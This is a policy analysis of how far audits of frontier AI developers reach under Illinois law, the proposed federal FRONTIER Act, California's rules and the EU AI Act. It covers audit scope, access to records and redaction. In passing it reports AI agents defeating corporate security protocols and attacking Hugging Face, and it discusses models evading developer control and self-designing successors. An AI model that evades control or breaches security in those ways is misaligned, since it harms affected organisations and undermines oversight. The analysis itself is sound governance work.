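# What independent audits of AI developers may leave out: scope exemptions and internal safety decisions

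## What an audit of an AI developer covers, and how matters are left out

In an audit of an AI developer, a qualified party systematically examines the company's records, technology and claims, then tells other people whether the claims are accurate or whether the company meets a standard. The developers discussed here are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best. Illinois legally requires the largest developers to undergo outside audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require third-party safety reviews nationally. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require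 independent audits of AI models*.

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives the example of a regional insurer that sets its premiums with an AI system and advertises the fairest rates possible. After customers complain, an auditor writes test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. A patient customer might have discovered this too, but the auditor also has access to the insurer's systems and development practices. There the auditor finds that the quotes are higher because the system relies on old data from a time when those districts had many young drivers and therefore more accidents.

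The audit criterion is the standard an auditor measures a company against. For the insurer, it is the advertised claim. For a frontier developer, it may be a statute or the company's own frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company will assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. The audit scope is the set of subjects, records, systems and dates that the auditor is assigned to examine. A clean audit report means only that the auditor found nothing wrong within that scope and against that criterion, though readers may take it to mean much more.

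### Who hires, who pays and who reads

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of examination, and the differences matter because each one answers to somebody else.

| | Who hires the examiner | Who pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | The developer, sometimes under a legal duty | Usually the developer | Board and executives, sometimes a regulator; the public gets a summary |
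| Model evaluation | The developer, by private contract | Arrangements vary; many evaluators are nonprofits | The developer; the public sees what the parties agree to publish |
| Government inspection | Nobody: an agency sends its own staff | The taxpayer | The agency, which can order changes |
| Internal audit | The company | The company | The board and senior management |

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, both nonprofits, mostly give the model questions and tasks and study its responses. Brundage and colleagues found that they rarely get more than a few weeks for this work, and often only days, under confidential contracts whose terms the developer can shape. An evaluation can be part of an audit, but on its own it does not examine the company that developed the model.

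Government inspectors have legal powers that contractors lack. Food regulators take random samples along the supply chain, and European market authorities spot-check products and can order recalls. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models before release, but developers participate voluntarily, so this work is closer to evaluation than inspection.

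External auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit pays them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm two reasons to keep Enron happy. In November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) listed who should license and pay the auditors of AI companies among the open questions for the next Congress.

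Internal audit is the least familiar of these to outsiders, although listed companies, banks and public bodies have long had it. It is a standing function that checks whether a company's governance, risk management and controls work, and it reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what one would look like at an AI developer and divide its work into three levels. A model-level audit checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour and whether filters block harmful output. A system-level audit covers access controls, logging, incident response and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and who can object to or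 override them. Findings cost less and stay valid longer at each successive level. Those about models go out of date fastest because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards.

A company can staff the audit function with employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees know how the company works and can see confidential material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own employer impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must either send it sensitive material or restrict what it sees. Gomez and colleagues lean towards employing a chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. The professional norm for high-risk areas is a yearly audit, with rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major model release every 110 days, so a yearly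 audit may well report on a model that the company has already replaced.

Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to the data, records and people they need. If a company restricts that access, as an AI developer might with model weights, the auditors should offer only "limited" assurance and explain how the restriction affects their conclusions. In principle, then, internal audit has the fewest restrictions on access of any examination. But its findings go to the board, and the public learns of them only if the company chooses to disclose them.

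Executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that combines several of these examinations. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the internal and external reports. The accord is voluntary and sets no detailed standards for what the external auditor must test.

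### Models, evaluations and governance records

An auditor can examine an AI developer's models, the evaluations the developer ran on them, and the governance records that show how people in the company made decisions. Any of these can contain evidence of a safety decision.

A developer might keep virology papers in a model's training data because the model does worse on biology questions without them. An outsider who queries the finished model may notice that it knows a lot of virology, but needs the training documentation to learn that somebody weighed the risk and chose to keep the papers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators rarely if ever received even basic documents of that kind.

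Suppose the same developer planned a four-week test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, then cut it to five days to keep the launch date. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, so finding nothing dangerous in five days is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in four weeks. To judge the cut, an auditor would want the test logs, the prompts, the scoring rules and the original plan.

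Finally, suppose a safety committee approves the release, although two of its members had asked in writing for the full four weeks. This disagreement is recorded in the minutes, approval emails and message threads, not in the model or the test results. Brundage and colleagues include such records among the material an auditor may need, along with interviews of staff and board members.

Outside examiners have so far mostly examined models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and noted that assessors usually cannot see internal processes or the AI systems a company uses only in-house. In one partial exception, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and worked from the company's methodology, evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards.

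Reading only the governance records would also be a mistake. Gomez and colleagues recount that the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them. An auditor who read only those documents could have been satisfied.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what a rule or its own framework requires, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate exercises. For example, a developer's framework might require only that a senior manager consider biological risk before each release. If the manager considers it for ten minutes, signs a form and approves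 the release, a compliance auditor could check the form, interview the manager and correctly report that the developer followed its framework in full. An adequacy assessor would have to report that such a brief review by one person provides little protection.

Real frameworks contain much more than that, but some of their wording has the same weakness. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, a clause it cannot breach because "may" permits consultation without requiring it. Homewood and colleagues propose replacing such clauses with conditional commitments, which would oblige the company to consult experts when a specified trigger occurs. They also propose that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check.

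Brundage and colleagues want audits to go beyond a company's own claims and apply outside standards, including informal best practice, because verifying a trivial claim has limited value. But these standards are underdeveloped. Organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability, and the pass mark of an evaluation is often unwritten. A verdict on adequacy therefore depends more on the assessor's own judgement, and a developer that dislikes it has more room to argue. A verdict on compliance is easier to defend, but it misses whatever the framework leaves out.

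### How a matter falls outside an audit

The cut from four weeks to five days is a useful test case, since an outsider could miss it for quite different reasons. A matter can drop out of an audit in any of these ways:

- The developer is below a threshold. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that never became law, covered only models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so the maker of a smaller model could have cut its tests freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would rather set the threshold by features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.
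- The definition of harm excludes it. If an audit covers only mass casualties and very large financial damage, a model that turns down job applicants because of their race is outside it. Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-wrote a paper with a warning of this kind: Broadband Breakfast reports its point that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.
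- The criterion does not mention it. If the developer's framework promises a pathogen test but sets no minimum length, the auditor can only confirm that a test took place.
- A subject exemption names it. This is a clause that removes a named subject from the audit, as American law does for the Federal Reserve's deliberations on monetary policy. If a clause exempted "commercial strategy", the developer could file the meeting that cut the test under launch planning.
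- The record is privileged or secret. Legal privilege is a rule that lets a party withhold certain communications, chiefly those with its lawyers, so a developer that asked its law firm about the shortened test could keep the firm's memo from the auditor.
- The developer refuses access as unnecessary. The auditor asks for the message thread in which staff argued about the five days, and the developer replies that the final test report is enough.

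Thresholds, definitions of harm, criteria and exemptions set an audit's scope before it begins. Lawmakers write most of these, but when the criterion is the company's own framework, the company sets part of the scope itself. Other limits, such as privilege and refused access, arise during the audit. If they prevent the auditor from examining something that a conclusion depends on, the result is a scope limitation.

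A reader of an audit report is more likely to notice a scope limitation than a narrow scope. An auditor who asked for the message thread and did not get it can record that and weaken the conclusion accordingly. If the audit criterion sets no minimum test length, however, the auditor has nothing to record, and the report carries no qualification. California's new rules for AI auditors require each report to set out its scope and objectives, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This gives readers some help, but they still have to work out what fell outside that scope and those objectives.

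Auditors can also miss a limitation themselves, because they are unlikely to ask for a record they have no reason to think exists. The completeness problem, as Brundage and colleagues call it, is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best existing practice they knew of in January 2026 reached the lowest level, and they judged the top two not yet feasible.

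### Redaction

Redaction is the removal of text from a report before other people read it. It happens after the examination, so it doesn't necessarily limit what the auditor can examine. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, a regulator, and giving everyone else a summary or a redacted version. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company's employees could read a lightly redacted copy under a confidentiality agreement.

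An outsider can check redactions without publishing the redacted text. METR did this with one safety document. It read the unredacted version and could then state publicly whether the removals in the public version were reasonable. An auditor can't do this for material it never saw. If a developer blacks out the committee's argument about the five-day test before handing over the minutes, that is a scope limitation for the auditor, though the developer may well call it redaction too.

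## American laws and bills: what the auditor must and may examine

Illinois has enacted a requirement for outside audits, and a bill in Congress would create two more. California regulates AI auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire one. In each place, how far an auditor can look into a company's internal decisions depends on a few definitions and some easily overlooked cross-references.

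### The duties that an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire a third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets this definition, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. Within these limits, the company picks its own auditor, who must show competence and experience of working with technical experts but needs no licence.

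The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains most of the act's duties on managing risk. The developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and internal governance. It must review the framework every year and publish a transparency report with each new model. It must send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.

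An auditor assigned to Section 10 does not have to check compliance with Sections 15 and 20. Section 15 gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Section 20 protects employees who disclose safety dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel for such disclosures.

Suppose a developer reports an incident after three weeks. Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor would check whether the framework does so and whether the company followed it. If the framework sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, the late report is a deviation and belongs in the audit. If the framework sets no deadline, the delay still violates Section 15, but the auditor has no duty to look for it.

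Another part of the act suggests that some legislators may have intended a wider audit. Section 17 lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's, but only if that law requires outside audits of the developer's risk assessments and its "critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least equivalent to those in Illinois. That condition makes most sense if the Illinois audit covers incident reporting too. The drafting is also imperfect, because a public-records exemption for employee reports refers to Section 30, although the rules on such reports are in Section 20.

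Still, the narrower reading is probably right. The same subsection gives the auditor unredacted versions of materials published "pursuant to this Act", so the drafters used the broader phrase when they wanted it. The narrower phrase was not a last-minute mistake either, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, already had the same audit clause.

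### What the Illinois auditor may see

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Illinois General Assembly did not provide a procedure for settling disagreements about what is necessary, or expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model.

The audit report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, and must explain any material deviation "and its rationale". It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. An organisation chart does not show whether a head of safety can stop a launch, so the auditor would want to see what happened the last time that person objected. This is a good argument for treating minutes and approval emails as reasonably necessary.

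Similarly, the reasons for a deviation are likely to be in the messages where people argued for it. But this second argument works only if the developer deviated from its framework or another duty in Section 10. If the developer followed a weak framework and made a poor decision within it, the auditor has to rely on the assessment of internal controls to justify asking for the discussion.

A developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers. These protocols govern how the auditor handles a document but do not let the developer withhold it. They could still weaken an audit, because an auditor who reads 300 pages of minutes without taking notes will struggle to compare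 them with test logs a week later or to show what a finding was based on. Illinois does not require the protocols to be reasonable or narrow.

The act also does not expressly require the auditor to list requests that the developer refused. The report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, so an attentive reader might notice if it lists test results and policies but no minutes. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which could well lead them to disclose a serious scope limitation anyway. But a permissive auditor could comply with the act while giving readers much less warning than a cautious one would.

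### Who reads the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either office asks for access to the report, it also gets a redacted version. The developer makes the redactions, and the officials who oversee the act therefore have no express right to read the full report on whether the developer obeyed it.

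The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The Illinois General Assembly created no way for an official to challenge a redaction, so if a company redacts its reasons for skipping a safety test as a trade secret, the attorney general has to accept that claim.

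A developer may use security protocols to protect confidential business information, but may not redact the published report on that ground. Suppose the auditor's report mentions that an executive wanted to launch before a competitor. The developer could restrict the underlying email to a reading room, but it could remove the sentence from the published report only on one of the listed grounds, and a wish to launch first is hard to describe as a trade secret.

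The state's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to incident reports, assessments of internal use, auditors' working papers that reach the state, or unredacted audit reports held by the agency or the attorney general. The last exemption is odd, because no clause requires a developer to hand over an unredacted report. Perhaps legislators were thinking of copies that the attorney general might obtain in a lawsuit.

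The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer risks a penalty if it has no audit, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Withholding a document from the auditor is not on the list. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary documents does not meet the act's requirement, but would first have to find out that the developer withheld them, perhaps from an employee.

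### Which risks count as catastrophic

The audit also depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", because a frontier AI framework only has to deal with risks of that kind. In Illinois this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will make a material contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

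- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves a gap for cyberattacks that people direct. If a criminal gang supervised a model while it wrote malware that did $2 billion of damage, the attack would involve human oversight and none of the listed weapons. The risk of such an attack would fall outside the Illinois definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. A developer could leave that risk out of its framework, and a compliance auditor would have nothing to report.

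The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has almost the same definition but adds cyber weapons to the first item, which closes much of the gap. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available, so help that an expert would find basic could count.

Both the Illinois act and the federal bill exclude three sources of risk. One is information that anyone can get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Under this exclusion, a model that recites a published laboratory protocol creates no catastrophic risk, but one that collects the steps from forty papers, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes might well do so, since nobody has published that combination. The developer has to decide which case applies. To check that decision, an auditor would need to see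 how the developer compared the model's answers with what was already public.

Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded. If a military agency lawfully uses a model in an offensive cyber operation, the risk from that operation does not count, but the risk from other users of the same model does. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the developer's own decisions. If the company removes a safeguard from the version it sells to the military, it might tell the auditor that its internal discussion of the change concerned lawful federal activity. The auditor might answer that removing the safeguard was an act of the company.

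The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It might apply, for example, if a model formatted the input file for a separate control program and that program then failed because of its own faults. This exclusion seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

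Auditors may also have less to examine when a company uses a model it has not released. In Illinois the framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The Illinois General Assembly did not define "extensively", so a developer that lets 30 engineers write code with an unreleased model might call that limited use and skip the review. The framework must separately cover catastrophic risk from internal use, without that qualifier, so the company could not ignore the subject. But it would have some freedom to decide when a formal review must happen, and therefore when there should be minutes for an auditor to read. The U.S. House of Representatives bill refers to the decision whether to use the model internally, without requiring that the use be extensive.

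### The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit

Representative Obernolte's bill would create two examinations with different standards. Section 4(c) would require an annual compliance audit of every "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A developer with yearly revenue of $300 million and $2 billion in such spending would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one. The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

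Much of Section 4(c) matches the Illinois clause word for word, including the rules on payment, the security protocols and most of the report's contents. An important difference is that the auditor would get timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor could therefore interview members of a safety committee and look at the company's monitoring tools, while an Illinois auditor would have to argue that "materials" covers both.

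The federal bill's audit criterion, however, is narrower than Illinois's. The Illinois auditor checks the developer against Section 10, and so can report that a framework omits one of the ten required topics. The federal auditor would check only whether the developer complied with its published framework. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, which should prevent the emptiest ones, but the government, not the compliance auditor, would check frameworks against those requirements.

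### The independent verification assessment

The second examination, in Section 5, applies to "very large" developers, those that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months. They would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, for continuing assessment. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance practices, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which includes assessing how the company makes decisions. For example, if a committee approved a release without reading the test results, the IVO could report a governance failure even if the framework required only that the committee meet. Section 5 also expressly covers risks from internal use.

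The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On the simplest reading, the IVO would compare expected values:

$$\sum_i p_i B_i > \sum_j q_j H_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a benefit $B_i$, and $q_j$ is the probability of a catastrophe that does harm $H_j$. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected harm of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion. The bill sets no upper limit on the risk, and leaves the method for weighing deaths against economic gains to the IVO and the regulations.

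This standard makes it hard to keep commercial matters from the assessor. A developer that wants credit for a model's benefits has to show what they are, and its forecasts of those benefits are likely to be in the same documents as the launch plan and revenue targets. An IVO could reasonably ask for those documents even if no safety team wrote them.

Section 5 also has stronger rules on access. The developer must provide unredacted materials and records, and access to staff and systems. It may impose security protocols only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any "material limitation on scope, access, or information", along with the period covered, the materials reviewed and the methods used. So if the IVO asks for a material message thread and does not get it, the Under Secretary should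 learn of the refusal. The annual audit under Section 4(c) has no equivalent reporting duty. In both cases, a developer that wrongly refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but none of these provisions helps with a record that the IVO does not know about.

An IVO must report at least every six months. Its report recommends corrective actions, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding or investigate an incident.

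The licensing rules give an IVO a reason to write down its doubts. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, but the IVO can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Lawsuits would put much less pressure on a licensed IVO, because it would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

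### Which federal officials see the full reports

The Under Secretary would receive each IVO report at the same time as the developer, before the developer could redact it. The US attorney general could also request the full report and the supporting materials, which might include a company's minutes if the IVO had relied on them. Refusing such a request is not among the violations that carry a fine under Section 5, though the attorney general could still seek an injunction.

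It is less clear what state attorneys general who opt in would receive. One subsection lets them receive the reports that IVOs prepare, but another has developers send them redacted copies. Developers would give the public a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The attorney general or one of these state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad, and the Under Secretary could also start a review without a request. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper, and could read the full text in private. Journalists and researchers would have no right to request a review. The bill doesn't specify what happens when a redaction fails the review, though a developer that refused to restore the text would risk a penalty for improper publication.

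The provisions are unclear about whether the Under Secretary receives an unredacted report of the annual compliance audit. Section 4(c)(4) requires the developer to send a redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the attorney general and participating state attorneys general, and Section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general access to a redacted version on request. But Section 4(f)(2)(C) requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under Section 4, which includes the audit report, to also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

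A developer could argue that the specific clauses on audit reports override the general rule on redactions, which is a common way to read a statute. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives this reading some support, since it mentions only the redacted report. The Under Secretary could reply that a developer can obey both rules by sending both copies. This second reading is probably better, because the first would exclude audit reports from a rule whose wording plainly covers them. But it makes the Under Secretary's right to request a redacted copy fairly pointless, since the Under Secretary would already have the full report. On either reading, the attorney general gets only the redacted version. The bill allows the Under Secretary to make regulations on redaction procedures, which might settle the matter if Congress doesn't.

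The bill exempts the IVO reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary holds from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but this exemption covers only Section 5. To keep an unredacted compliance audit confidential, a developer would have to rely on the Act's ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The table compares the Illinois audit with the two federal examinations.

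| | Audit criterion | Access | Main exclusions | Who gets the unredacted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | Section 10 of the act, including the duty to follow the framework | Materials reasonably necessary | The three excluded sources of risk; incident-reporting deadlines; whistleblower duties | The developer; no official has an express right to it |
| FRONTIER Act annual audit | The developer's published framework | Materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary | The three excluded sources of risk; whatever the framework omits | The developer and, on one reading, the Under Secretary |
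| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Whether mitigation makes anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | As above, with unredacted materials | The three excluded sources of risk | The developer and the Under Secretary; the attorney general on request |

### What would happen to state audits

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. A state would have difficulty sustaining the argument that a law already on the books is not "new", because the ban covers enforcement as well as adoption and the office lists these three laws as targets.

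The largest developers would probably be examined more thoroughly after the swap, because Illinois has nothing like the IVO assessment. The benefit is less clear for a company that is large under both texts but too small for Section 5. Its auditor would gain access to staff and systems, but would no longer have to check whether the framework covers what the law requires.

States would keep their general laws, rules for organisations that deploy AI systems, protections for minors and rules on government purchasing. Audits that test employers' hiring software for discrimination, such as those New York City requires, would therefore be largely unaffected, as long as the state or city puts no duties on the model's developer.

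The bill, whose text is dated 22 July 2026, is not law. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California was still complaining that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight of AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

### California's auditors

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law lets companies design their own risk practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. It does not require private audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

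In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of them, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as the first framework of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers may hire an IVO, but independent testing is currently voluntary, as CIO Dive noted when Newsom signed the bills.

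A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813, written before it became law, describes a "covered audit" as either an audit of whether an AI system or model complies with applicable state law or an assessment of a system or model against an advanced safety standard. An IVO is an auditor that the state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise.

According to a California State Senate analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required. As long as no state statute required audits of frontier developers, the rules would not have applied to anyone who audited them voluntarily. The later definition in the Assembly analysis is broader. It does not depend on a legal duty, so it could also cover voluntary audits.

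In both versions, the object of the audit is an AI system or model. Illinois auditors examine whether a company met its obligations, which leads fairly naturally to questions about who approved a release and why. A Californian auditor might ask the same questions if the safety standard covers governance, or if the answers help explain the model's behaviour. But the definition gives the auditor less to rely on if a company objects that its board minutes are not part of the model. This is one reason the duty to state scope and objectives in each report, which Mondaq described, is useful in California. Readers could at least see whether the auditor had examined only a model or the company's decisions as well.

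### Executive Order N-9-26 and its recommendations

Newsom then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists several proposals that the order put to a group of experts. Under these proposals, frontier companies might have to host an IVO on site for regular audits and have an IVO verify their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether a "kill switch" for dangerous models works.

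An auditor working on site for an IVO might learn within the week that testing was cut short, while the company can still run the missing tests, rather than at the next yearly audit. But working on the premises does not by itself give the auditor the right to attend a meeting or read its minutes, so the access terms would matter as much as they do in Illinois.

The experts also had to consider widening the definition of the incidents developers must report so that it covers loss of control. In July, for example, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Illinois counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill does not have.

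According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order's recommendations were due by 16 November 2026, the application criteria for IVOs are due by 1 May 2027, and the state must complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

The state published the recommendations on 18 November. Four experts advised on them: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations as saying that the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and that independent bodies should test and verify compliance throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state should also be able to order an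 emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input.

The first recommendation would have auditors apply a state standard as well as the company's own framework, so they could object to weak safeguards even at a company that kept every promise in its framework. Verification during training would also cover decisions made long before a launch, such as whether to continue training a model after a worrying test result. The governor's announcement does not specify which internal records the verifiers could demand or whether the state would read their reports in full.

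Making these recommendations binding would require changes to California's laws. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, Section 9 would block much of what they propose for catastrophic risk, including mandatory outside verification. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not replace those measures, because it sets no audit scope.

### Exemptions for named subjects

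The Illinois act, the May amendment in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill contain no exemptions by subject, including for commercial strategy. The exclusion for lawful federal activity comes closest, but it removes a source of risk and does not mention private staff discussions. A developer that wanted to keep a meeting from its auditor would have to argue that the record is not reasonably necessary, that the risk is not catastrophic, or that some other law, such as legal privilege, protects the record. The auditor can dispute each claim by pointing to what the meeting decided, regardless of how the agenda described it.

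## European rules on outside evaluation and audit

The European Union does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires them to assess and reduce the risks of their models and gives the European Commission powers to check that they comply. A Code of Practice adds outside evaluators, who test models but do not audit the company. The EU already requires private audits under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies to online platforms and search engines.

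### What the AI Act excludes

The act's strictest duties for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

One exclusion covers AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). It applies to private contractors as well as governments. The legislators justified the military part by citing the EU treaties and the special character of defence policy (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 24*).

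This exclusion barely affects general-purpose models. It applies to AI systems, which are products built around a model, and only when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to a bank and an army can't use the army contract to keep the model's safety tests from the Commission. It would have a stronger argument for withholding tests of a separate version built only for a defence ministry. Even then the boundary is uncertain, because national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out. For example, police officers and intelligence agents might use the same system to look for the same suspect.

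The research exclusion matters more. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also describes these activities as outside the regulation. The exclusion depends on the stage a model has reached, regardless of what people in the company were discussing.

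Once a model is released, however, the Commission can ask about much of what happened beforehand. A developer that cut its pathogen test from four weeks to five days made that decision during development, but it must rely on the five-day result to show that it assessed the released model properly. The Commission can then ask how it ran the test. The exclusion therefore protects developers most when they abandon a model or keep it for their own staff.

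Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt from the AI Act because it is used only in-house. A recital to the act says that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot might not meet these conditions. Some duties also start during development. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

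### Models that escape from tests

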